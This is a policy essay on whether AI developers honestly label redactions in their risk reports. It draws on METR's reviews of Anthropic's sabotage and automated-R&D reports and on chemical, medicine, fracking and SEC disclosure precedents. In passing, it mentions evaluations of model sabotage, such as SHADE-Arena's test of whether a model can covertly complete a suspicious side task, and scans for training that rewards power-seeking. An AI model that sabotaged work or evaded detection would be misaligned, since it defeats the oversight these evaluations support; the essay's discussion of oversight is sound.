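Most of the direct evidence on whether an AI developer labels its redactions honestly comes from METR, a nonprofit that has read several of Anthropic's risk reports in full and published reviews of them. METR found the labels it assessed to be broadly accurate. But it has checked very few hazard claims, all from a company that invited it to review them, and some of its most useful findings concerned text that had not been redacted.

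### What METR found behind the black bars

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), released in October 2025, assesses sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own will contribute to a catastrophe. It describes itself as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might later impose. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted text and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

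METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
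- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

Checking whether a redaction is material adds to the passage tests described earlier, because a developer can label a redaction correctly and still remove the evidence its conclusion depends on.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this to give readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

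Anthropic gave two general reasons for the redactions, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the missing text and thought the balance reasonable. However, its explanation is mostly about business. METR points out that the details would plausibly help competitors, but doesn't identify which redactions would have helped someone misuse a model. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the text the safety reason covered, which an itemised justification would have shown.

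METR did get readers a little more information. Anthropic argued that its conclusions also applied to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, but redacted some of the evidence on how that model differed from Opus 4. It also redacted an estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. (Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computation.) METR considered only these redactions material. On METR's advice, Anthropic disclosed in an added summary that it had shared this evidence with METR. Readers could learn from the summary what kind of evidence existed, but they still had to trust METR about what it showed.

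By March 2026 Anthropic was explaining each redaction in a separate footnote. Its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, and Anthropic marked four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

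These small corrections matter under California's SB 53, which doesn't cover merely sensitive business information and treats a developer's cybersecurity separately from public safety. The hazard claim seems to have been true but incomplete. Operational security usually means protecting an organisation's own systems and procedures, so readers would have learned from METR's wording that Anthropic was protecting itself as well as the public.

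METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought the company could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. A freedom-of-information judge would probably have ordered Anthropic to release that information.

### Problems outside the redactions

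For the March review, METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned of problems that the published report didn't mention. Anthropic said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about the report's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of tasks, though people had done a basic check of those.

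METR didn't examine whether Anthropic should have included such things in the report. METR published these two itself, so the public learned about them only because an outsider had asked.

A more serious example came in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no redactions to assess, because Anthropic hadn't submitted any for comment. But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, above all a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

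One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR said Anthropic had miscounted the missing response as a negative one. The error affected only one answer out of 16, but the others were weaker evidence than they looked. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. METR, which had also seen the questionnaire, thought its title and framing might have biased staff towards understating what the model could do.

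METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, including its own tests. It said Anthropic's section didn't establish the conclusion. An auditor allowed to read only the redacted text would have found nothing wrong with the section.

Anthropic's August 2026 report raised a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with METR's account of the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

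The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt. The doubt mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. METR did agree that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

### The November assessment and its missing evidence

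On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

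thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the full version ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

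Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, as quoted by METR, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

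This redaction was openly made for both safety and commercial reasons. Reading the full text wouldn't help reviewers separate the two, because the developers who might follow the roadmap are also Anthropic's competitors. The same was true when OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4.

The safety argument might still be right. If AI is already speeding up AI research, a method that lets a careless company do the same could be one of the most dangerous things a developer could publish. But the argument is stronger for some redactions than for others. A list of training methods would give rivals something to copy, while a graph showing only that progress had sped up would mostly confirm what they suspected. A reviewer with the full text can tell these cases apart without knowing whether safety or commercial confidentiality mattered more to Anthropic.

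METR's contract let it tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This partly substitutes for an itemised justification, and is much better than a notice saying only that the company had removed confidential information.

### One developer and a handful of reports

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of four Anthropic risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of the reviews covered only particular sections. The page lists no reviews of other developers' risk reports, though METR has tested OpenAI's models and internal monitoring.

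The most detailed assessment of redaction labels covers the five redactions of March 2026, only one of which was a hazard claim. Even if half of all hazard claims were false, a reviewer who checked just one would have a 50% chance of finding it genuine.

The reviews deal with sabotage, misaligned models and automated research, and they also leave out the subjects where a hazard claim is most believable. In May METR said that it lacked expertise in areas such as chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, and it didn't review the report's sections on those weapons. If Anthropic had blacked out a harmless sentence in those sections and called it dangerous, METR wouldn't have noticed.

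*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report, without the deeper access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators.

Anthropic chose its reviewer, too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't done so when the August report came out, as thezvi noted. A developer that expects an embarrassing review can choose not to ask for one. Anthropic's record is therefore weak evidence about companies that have never let anyone compare their redactions with the full text, and it may make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

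### What METR conceded to get access

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote a public report covering all four.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of participation. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would say nothing about it. The public report would therefore have looked the same if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn.

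Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. It admitted that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text did not mark where.

METR set what it called a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator might have found those useful. The companies have the stronger position in these negotiations because METR can't write a review without a developer's cooperation, and developers can manage without the review.

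The terms also had the advantage of giving the companies no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

The same kind of editing affects METR's tests of individual models. When someone asked what was missing from its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato replied on a public forum that METR had removed details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report. He said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. This list was three lines long and posed no danger, so METR could have included it in the evaluation.

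### Why limited access is still worth having

A review on these terms is arguably worse than none, because it gives the company credibility it hasn't fully earned. A reader who sees "METR agrees" may not realize that the company chose METR, decided what to show it and edited the result.

That worry would be more persuasive if METR had only praised Anthropic. In May, METR said that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the company's conclusion, and in November it said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but allowed it without redactions. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while it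 checked the text.

The reviews also improved the documents. A draft of the first review contained 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms of Anthropic's report. The final version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because, according to METR, Anthropic had dealt with some of the problems. Readers of the public report benefited from corrections to arguments they could not have checked themselves.

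Access like this is most valuable when a hazard is real, because a trusted reader can confirm it without making the passage public. Even the November assessment showed outsiders that the stated conclusions depended on evidence they couldn't see. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. That seems right, as long as a voluntary review doesn't become an excuse for refusing a compulsory one.

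### A test that needs the full text

A reviewer with full access can also look for a pattern across many redactions. Suppose a developer's reports contain 40 test results, and the developer has redacted 13 of them for "public safety". An outsider sees 13 black bars. The reviewer can read what is under them and sort all 40 results by whether they would make a reader think the risk higher (unfavourable) or lower (favourable):

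| | Redacted | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Favourable | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

The developer redacted 9 of the 12 unfavourable results (75 percent) and 4 of the 28 favourable ones (14 percent). If the 13 redactions had been placed at random, about four would have fallen on unfavourable results on average. The probability of nine or more doing so is about 4 in 10,000 (about 4.7 million of roughly 12 billion possible placements). This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which counts only patterns at least as skewed towards redacting unfavourable results.

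The figure of 4 in 10,000 means that the developer's choice of redactions almost certainly depended on the results, or on something connected with them. It isn't the probability that the developer is honest. The connection could be innocent, because a successful attack on a filter is both bad news and dangerous to describe, so a scrupulous developer would also redact more of its bad results than its good ones.

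To separate the two explanations, the reviewer has to compare like with like. Here are two developers with exactly the same totals as in the first table:

| | Developer A: unfavourable redacted | Developer A: favourable redacted | Developer B: unfavourable redacted | Developer B: favourable redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains hazardous details | 9 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Text contains no hazardous details | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 24 |
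| All results | 9 of 12 | 4 of 28 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 28 |

Developer A redacted every hazardous passage and nothing else, so the whole gap comes from its bad results being more often dangerous to describe. Developer B also redacted five harmless passages, and all five contained bad results. Five picked at random from its 32 harmless results would all be bad about 3 times in 10,000. Developer B's hazard claims therefore look much more like pretexts than Developer A's, although the two were indistinguishable in the first table.

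The comparison is only as reliable as the sorting of passages, and a specialist who knows that the developer redacted a passage may be quicker to call it dangerous. The reviewer should therefore give the specialist copies that don't mark which passages the developer redacted, with the scores removed where possible, and should fix the categories before counting anything.

Developer B's staff might still have been honestly over-cautious about publishing bad scores, but the pattern would give the reviewer a good reason to ask for emails and interviews.

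Most single reports are too short for this test. If a developer redacted only five of the 40 results, three or more of the five would be unfavourable about 15 percent of the time by chance. Reviewers would usually have to combine several reports, which is easier for someone with continuing access than for an auditor who visits once. A developer that knew about the test could also defeat it by redacting some harmless favourable results, or by leaving unfavourable ones out of the report.

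### Choosing who reads the text

No existing type of reviewer is strong in every respect:

| | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor, as in Illinois | Right to the unredacted text from 2028 | Depends on whom the developer hires | No other financial tie, but the developer chooses and pays | Developer publishes the findings and may redact them |
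| Nonprofit, such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to show | METR is strong on autonomous models, weaker on weapons and cybersecurity | Sells no competing model, but needs developers' goodwill | Set by contract |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Mostly by agreement | Can combine model testing with official security expertise | No commercial stake, but needs cooperation and answers to a government | Can publish, within its agreements and security rules |
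| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Right to demand documents | Often has to hire or borrow specialists | Needs no invitation, but faces political pressure | Limited by confidentiality duties |

Illinois requires developers to show an auditor the full text, so the auditor doesn't depend on an invitation as METR does. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to accept a doubtful justification for a redaction. Developers might also choose firms that are good at checking procedures but know little about pathogens. Such a firm could confirm that every redaction has an explanation without being able to tell whether the explanation is true.

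A government institute is probably the best reviewer for a hazard claim about biology or cyberattacks, because it has no product to protect and can bring in people who already handle dangerous information. It may be less suited to a claim that involves the government's own interests, such as a redaction for national security. A nonprofit has more freedom to criticise both the company and the government, if its contract allows it.

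Only a body with legal powers can make a developer show it a passage the developer wants to withhold. In the United States that could be Congress, and thezvi suggests that it subpoena METR's full November report. Regulators can act on what they read even if they can't publish it. A nonprofit whose contract forbids it to describe a false label may be able to do little more than say it disagrees.

Giving the text to more people also makes a leak more likely. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably ask reviewers to read the most dangerous passages at its own offices, as Illinois allows. It has a much weaker case for withholding a changed threshold or a survey result from a reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality, because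 a leak of either would mainly embarrass the company.

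## Ruling on disputed redactions and deterring false claims

METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, but it can't make Anthropic lift one. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and company shares have had more power over secrecy claims, and their records show that companies make fewer claims when an official will check them. For AI, the fines under current law are too small to deter a valuable false claim, even if a regulator reviews every redaction. Correcting false claims before the developer can profit from them would do more to deter them.

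### Chemical companies' claims before and after 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the chemicals they make and can claim that parts of it are confidential. Before 2016, the agency could challenge these claims but rarely had to check them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that EPA challenged about 14 claims a year and that companies withdrew nearly all of those. EPA had picked claims that looked weak, so this doesn't mean most claims were false, but companies were evidently making some that they weren't prepared to defend.

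Since Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA has had to review, within 90 days, any claim that the identity of a chemical on the market is secret. It must also review a representative sample of at least a quarter of other claims, apart from some exempt categories. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency had decided 10,693 cases by April 2025. It approved 61 percent in full, denied 28 percent in full and approved the other 11 percent in part.

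The first reviews were much more lenient. By June 2019, EPA had issued 523 full approvals, 34 split decisions and 15 denials, ten of them still open to appeal, according to figures reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, complained that EPA had explained 608 approvals with the same sentence, which said only that the claims met the legal requirements. By contrast, EPA's running totals imply that it denied 196 cases and fully approved 150 in the six months to April 2025.

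Reviewers may have become stricter, or the later claims may have been weaker. EPA also changed how it counts cases in 2021. A company can lose because it failed to justify a claim properly, even if the secret was real, so the 28 percent doesn't measure how often companies were dishonest.

EPA has struggled to meet the 90-day limit for reviews. In July 2024, it had 5,862 cases under review, about three years' worth at the average rate since 2016. Still, the reviews led EPA to publish 579 formerly secret chemical identities in August 2023 and another 1,109 in May 2024, according to *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*.

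### European medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Under its Policy 0070, a company proposes redactions before publication and justifies each item it considers commercially confidential. EMA then decides which redactions to accept, and a company that disagrees can ask the EU's courts to stop publication.

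EMA reported that in the first year of publication it rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Only about 0.01 percent of some 1.3 million published pages ended up with one. The agency started from the position that clinical data are generally not confidential, which made a commercial claim hard to win. Companies may also have asked for more than they expected to get. (Redactions to protect patients' privacy are a separate matter.)

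Reviewing everything before publication can delay disclosure, though. EMA suspended most of this work at the end of 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and didn't resume it until September 2023. If an AI regulator had to approve every risk report before publication, a staff shortage could similarly keep the reports from the public.

### Fracking chemicals and the format that seemed to help

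Oil and gas companies frack wells by pumping in water, sand and chemicals to crack the rock. Many American states require them to list the chemicals on a public registry called FracFocus, but usually let them withhold an ingredient by calling it a trade secret. States do little to check these claims. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023) found in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* that the share of disclosure forms with at least one trade secret claim rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022.

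For a while there seemed to be a cheap solution. A traditional form lists each product, such as a corrosion inhibitor, with the chemicals in it, which gives competitors part of the recipe. Under the "systems approach", a company lists its products and its chemicals separately, so nobody can easily tell which chemical belongs to which product. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu studied forms from 2013 to 2015 and found that this format cut withholding by more than 75 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*

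FracFocus made the format its default in 2016, and the benefit soon disappeared. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, found that 76 percent of the new forms withheld something in the first full quarter after the change, compared with 93 percent of traditional forms. By the last quarter of 2018, the new forms withheld something slightly more often than the traditional ones, at 88 percent compared with 85. Only about 1 percent of forms had used the format before 2016, so the earlier study mostly measured volunteers, who may already have been more willing to disclose.

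California did much better than other states, with no ingredients withheld on any of its 370 forms. Companies in Virginia also used the new format every time, yet 49 percent of their forms withheld something, so the format alone can't explain California's result. California also requires companies to tell the state every ingredient, even those they claim as trade secrets. Trickey and colleagues suggest this as a possible model for other states, though they didn't test whether it caused the difference. In Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*, Konschnik offers a plausible reason why it might have, saying that companies won't bother to disclose properly if they think regulators don't take disclosure seriously.

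### What happened when companies could approve their own redactions

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have to publish their important contracts. Until April 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of one normally had to apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company sent the full text, identified each passage it wanted to redact, gave a legal ground and explained why investors didn't need the information. In the 2018 fiscal year, the SEC received 1,239 of these requests and granted 1,188.

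Companies now decide for themselves what to redact. They may remove terms that are not material to investors and would probably cause competitive harm if published. They must mark each gap, but they don't have to send the SEC an unredacted copy when they file, as Debevoise's *SEC Updates Processes for Expiring Confidential Treatment Orders* (2024) explains. SEC staff can still request one and ask the company to restore the text. Two investor and consumer groups warned that companies would redact more than the SEC would have allowed. The SEC answered that it could still scrutinise redactions and expected minimal harm to investors.

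The closest natural experiment for SB 53, which lets developers judge their own redactions, is the 2019 change that let companies do the same in SEC filings. Redactions became 23 percent more frequent after the change, according to *Redacted* (SMU Cox, 2023), a university's account of research by three accounting professors. Their paper, *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022), found that insiders traded more after their company filed a redacted contract than after it filed an unredacted one, and that this effect grew after 2019. Insiders know what the redacted text says, and they would have had less reason to trade if it didn't matter to investors.

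The 23 percent includes an unknown number of proper redactions. Applying to the SEC took time and lawyers' fees, so some companies had probably published terms they were entitled to hide. The rule also changed for everyone at once, which makes it hard to rule out other causes. Share prices absorbed information more slowly after redacted filings, but Thompson and colleagues didn't find that this delay grew after the rule change.

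Prior approval hadn't stopped companies from hiding bad news either. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting professors Bao, Kim and Su, describes their study of redaction requests under the old system. They estimated how much bad news managers were withholding from how heavily investors were betting against the shares, after adjusting for other factors. Companies with more hidden bad news made more requests in the next quarter. Poor results tended to follow those requests, while good results tended to follow requests made when there was little bad news, which is consistent with those companies protecting real trade secrets.

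This evidence is indirect, because Bao, Kim and Su didn't read the redacted passages. But they also found a stronger link between bad news and redaction at companies that faced less risk of being sued and less monitoring by large investors. That is consistent with companies hiding less when they have more to fear from getting caught.

A redaction can also hurt a company that isn't caught making a false claim. Verrecchia and Weber (2006) reasoned in *Redacted Disclosure* that traders who suspect others of knowing more will want a better price, which makes the company's shares more costly to trade. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that redacting companies received more letters from the SEC questioning their filings, especially about proprietary information.

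### What carries over to AI developers

These cases were mostly about commercial secrets. Reviewing a hazard claim takes scarcer expertise than an SEC official needs to judge whether a contract price would help a competitor. A mistake about a contract price mainly costs money, while a mistake about a hazard could help someone hurt people. None of the percentages above is an estimate of how many AI hazard claims are false.

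The companies' behaviour is more relevant. They dropped weak claims when EPA challenged them and redacted more when they no longer had to ask the SEC for permission. I can't see why AI developers would behave very differently, since they too save trouble by withholding a passage and lose little if nobody checks. The SEC's record also shows why a high approval rate isn't very reassuring. In one year, the number of requests it granted was about 96 percent of the number it received, and some companies were apparently still using the process to hide bad news.

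AI developers could borrow the fracking format. For example, a developer could list the kinds of attack it tried on its filter and separately give the total number that succeeded, without showing attackers which kind worked best. But the experience of FracFocus suggests that a safer way to disclose won't achieve much if companies have no reason to use it.

These regulators mostly didn't have to deal with companies switching to another justification for secrecy. A chemical company that loses its claim to commercial confidentiality has few other grounds to try, while an AI developer can cite public safety instead. If a regulator examines trade-secret claims strictly but accepts hazard claims on trust, it will probably get more hazard claims.

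### Five possible rulings

A regulator who has read a disputed passage can do more than uphold or lift the redaction. The table applies five possible rulings to the invented report from earlier, in which a developer marked five passages "public safety".

| Ruling | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The text would help someone do serious harm, and the cut is no larger than necessary | The model's advice on a laboratory step |
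| Relabel | The developer may withhold the text, but gave the wrong reason | The data filter's settings, which are a trade secret |
| Order a summary | Readers need a finding that the developer can separate from the sensitive details | How much data the filter removed, and whether the model suffered |
| Order release | No permitted reason applies | The decision to raise a threshold |
| Set an expiry date | The danger should pass | The filter's failure, while the filter was still off |

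A regulator that accepts a redaction should also explain why, without the boilerplate that EDF objected to. For example, it could write, "A biologist read this passage and agrees that it would help an amateur past a difficult step." The public would learn the reason for the redaction from this, with almost no benefit to an attacker.

If a redaction is relabelled as a trade secret, the passage stays redacted, but readers can argue about whether the developer should be allowed to protect itself, and the developer has to prove that the trade secret is real.

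A regulator should leave time for an appeal before releasing anything. EPA has to give a company at least 30 days' notice before disclosing information it has decided isn't confidential, according to Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. Text withheld under a hazard claim should stay sealed until the appeal is over, because a successful appeal can't undo publication.

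The chemicals law is also a model for expiry dates. Many confidentiality claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. The first were due to expire in June 2026, and EPA told companies to apply for an extension at least 30 days beforehand. Some information is exempt, including supplier names and the composition of mixtures, according to Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*. Companies have complained about the paperwork and worried that the agency's notices won't reach the right person.

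Ten years is far too long for most AI documents, and a yearly expiry date would suit them better. An expired hazard claim should trigger a new review rather than automatic publication. The developer might have let the claim lapse because it went bankrupt or missed an email, and the passage would be just as dangerous. Automatic publication is easier to defend for a trade secret, because the owner bears most of the loss if it forgets to apply for renewal.

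### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can mistakenly release hazardous information or protect a false claim of hazard. The first mistake is permanent, because people will copy a dangerous method once it is online, and an order to take it down may only draw attention to it. The regulator can correct the second mistake by publishing the passage later.

Wrongly withholding a passage can cause harm before the mistake is corrected. If the passage says that a safety filter often fails, customers may rely on that filter for a year, and a later apology won't undo any harm they suffer. A release can't be reversed, which is a good reason to wait for better information but not to withhold the passage forever.

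Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a passage is dangerous. Publishing it would do 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and withholding it for a year would do 6 units of harm if it isn't. The expected harm is 10 units from publishing now and 5.4 from withholding for a year. If a specialist could settle the question in a month, the expected harm from waiting for her answer would be only 0.45, which is half a unit times the 90 percent chance that the passage is harmless. A real specialist would sometimes be wrong, but her advice would be worth a month's delay even if she made quite a few mistakes.

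Regulators also make mistakes through badly designed rules. The D.C. Circuit (2024) struck down part of EPA's procedure for companies that report a chemical by a code number without knowing its identity. Such a company couldn't claim confidentiality for an identity it didn't know, and the court held that the rule allowed unlawful disclosure of protected information. Something similar could happen to AI developers if one developer's report describes a weakness that another developer's model shares. The regulator should hear from both before ordering release.

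Regulators can correct many false claims without this risk, because relabelling a passage or adding a summary releases no dangerous detail. A regulator that is too worried about the risk to publish a redacted passage can still stop a developer from telling readers that a cheap training method threatens their safety.

### When a false claim pays

A purely self-interested developer will make a false hazard claim if it gains more than it expects to lose. If it keeps the gain even when caught, the claim pays when:

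gain > chance of review × chance that the reviewer detects the falsehood × penalty

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose a regulator reviews 10 percent of redactions and recognises half of the false claims it reviews. The expected penalty for a false claim is then at most 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000. If hiding a bad test result saves a contract worth $2 million in profit, the developer has a financial incentive to hide it.

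Reviewing every redaction raises the expected penalty tenfold to $500,000, which is still too little to deter a false claim made to protect that contract. Even a reviewer who caught every false claim could raise it only to $1 million. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. To deter a false claim worth $5 million, the law would need a fine of $100 million if the regulator reviewed 10 percent of redactions, or $10 million if it reviewed all of them.

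The sum changes if the regulator also takes the gain away, for instance by ordering release before customers sign. Let *q* be the overall chance of getting caught. The developer now keeps its gain only if it escapes, so a false claim pays when (1 − *q*) × gain is greater than *q* × penalty. That gives these break-even points with a $1 million fine:

| Redactions reviewed | False claims detected on review | Claim pays above this gain, if the developer keeps it when caught | Claim pays above this gain, if the developer loses it when caught |
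|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $50,000 | about $53,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 100% | 90% | $900,000 | $9 million |

Taking away the gain deters much more than the fine does when the regulator reviews redactions thoroughly, but it makes almost no difference when the regulator rarely checks them. The regulator also has to act quickly. If it rules a year after a product launch, the developer has already made most of its money, and the third column is more accurate.

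These figures probably overstate the deterrent in California today. A million dollars is the maximum fine, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The attorney general also has to obtain the text and win in court on an untested reading of the act. But several false labels might count as several violations, and people would be less likely to believe a developer's next claim after catching it lying about one hazard, which could easily hurt the developer more than the fine.

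AI developers publish far fewer documents than chemical companies, so a small office could review every redaction, even with disputes and appeals. Suppose ten developers each publish four reports a year, with 20 redactions per report. If two specialists each spend four hours on each of those 800 redactions, the work takes 6,400 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs, before adding time for disputes and appeals.

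The harder problem is avoiding penalties for honest developers. If reviewers wrongly call 5 percent of genuine hazard claims false, and each mistake leads to the maximum fine, every honest redaction carries an expected penalty of $50,000. A developer might then publish dangerous information to avoid the fine. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree would cut the expected penalty to $2,500, but it would also lower the chance of catching a false claim from 50 to 25 percent. In practice, the reviewers would often make the same mistakes, so adding a second reviewer would reduce both figures by less.

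A better approach is to correct every wrong label but fine developers only for labels that no reasonable specialist could defend. The developer that claimed disclosing its changed threshold would endanger the public would be fined. The one that sincerely overestimated the danger of disclosing a test score would have to publish the score but would not be fined.

### Hattingh's two proposals

In September 2025, the legal scholar Hattingh examined AI bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. He objected that the bills let developers redact any genuine trade secret, even one the public needed to know to understand a catastrophic risk. He also thought developers would stretch the term, since nearly anything valuable and secret can qualify, including the knowledge that a method doesn't work.

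His first proposal is a public-interest exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer could still withhold that information on another ground, such as public safety. Hattingh wants the exception in place early because, in the takings cases, a company's reasonable expectation of secrecy strengthened its claim. If states protect every AI trade secret now, developers can later argue that they relied on that protection.

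Under his second proposal, the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the law. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend itself or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish an updated version. Hattingh leaves open whether review should be compulsory and whether an independent body should do it. He points out that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already allow challenges to secrecy claims.

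Hattingh considers the exception more important than the procedure, but for hazard claims I think the procedure matters more. Under his exception, a developer with an important trade secret would lose the right to withhold it as a trade secret but could still withhold it as a hazard, which gives the developer a strong reason to relabel it. In the invented report, the developer could no longer rely on trade secrecy for the parts of its filter settings that the public needed, so it would insist all the more that they were dangerous. The procedure would catch this only if it also covered hazard claims. Hattingh's draft provides for challenges to "a claim to trade secrecy", and a few more words would extend it to hazard claims.

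The exception shouldn't cover real hazards. Exact details of how an attack works might well help readers understand the risk better, but they would also help attackers. A summary checked by the regulator is better in those cases.

Developers would first object to the cost of the procedure. Hattingh replies that the exception would demand little unless somebody contested a claim. That is true, but only because the developer would again be judging its own claims. The procedure would cost a substantial amount, and the attorney general's lawyers would need outside scientists. EPA's backlog shows that reviews pile up when a legislature sets a deadline without providing enough staff to meet it. An AI regulator should therefore let developers publish on time with the redactions marked "not yet reviewed", instead of holding up the whole report as EMA's system did. Readers would at least know that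 nobody had confirmed the hazard.

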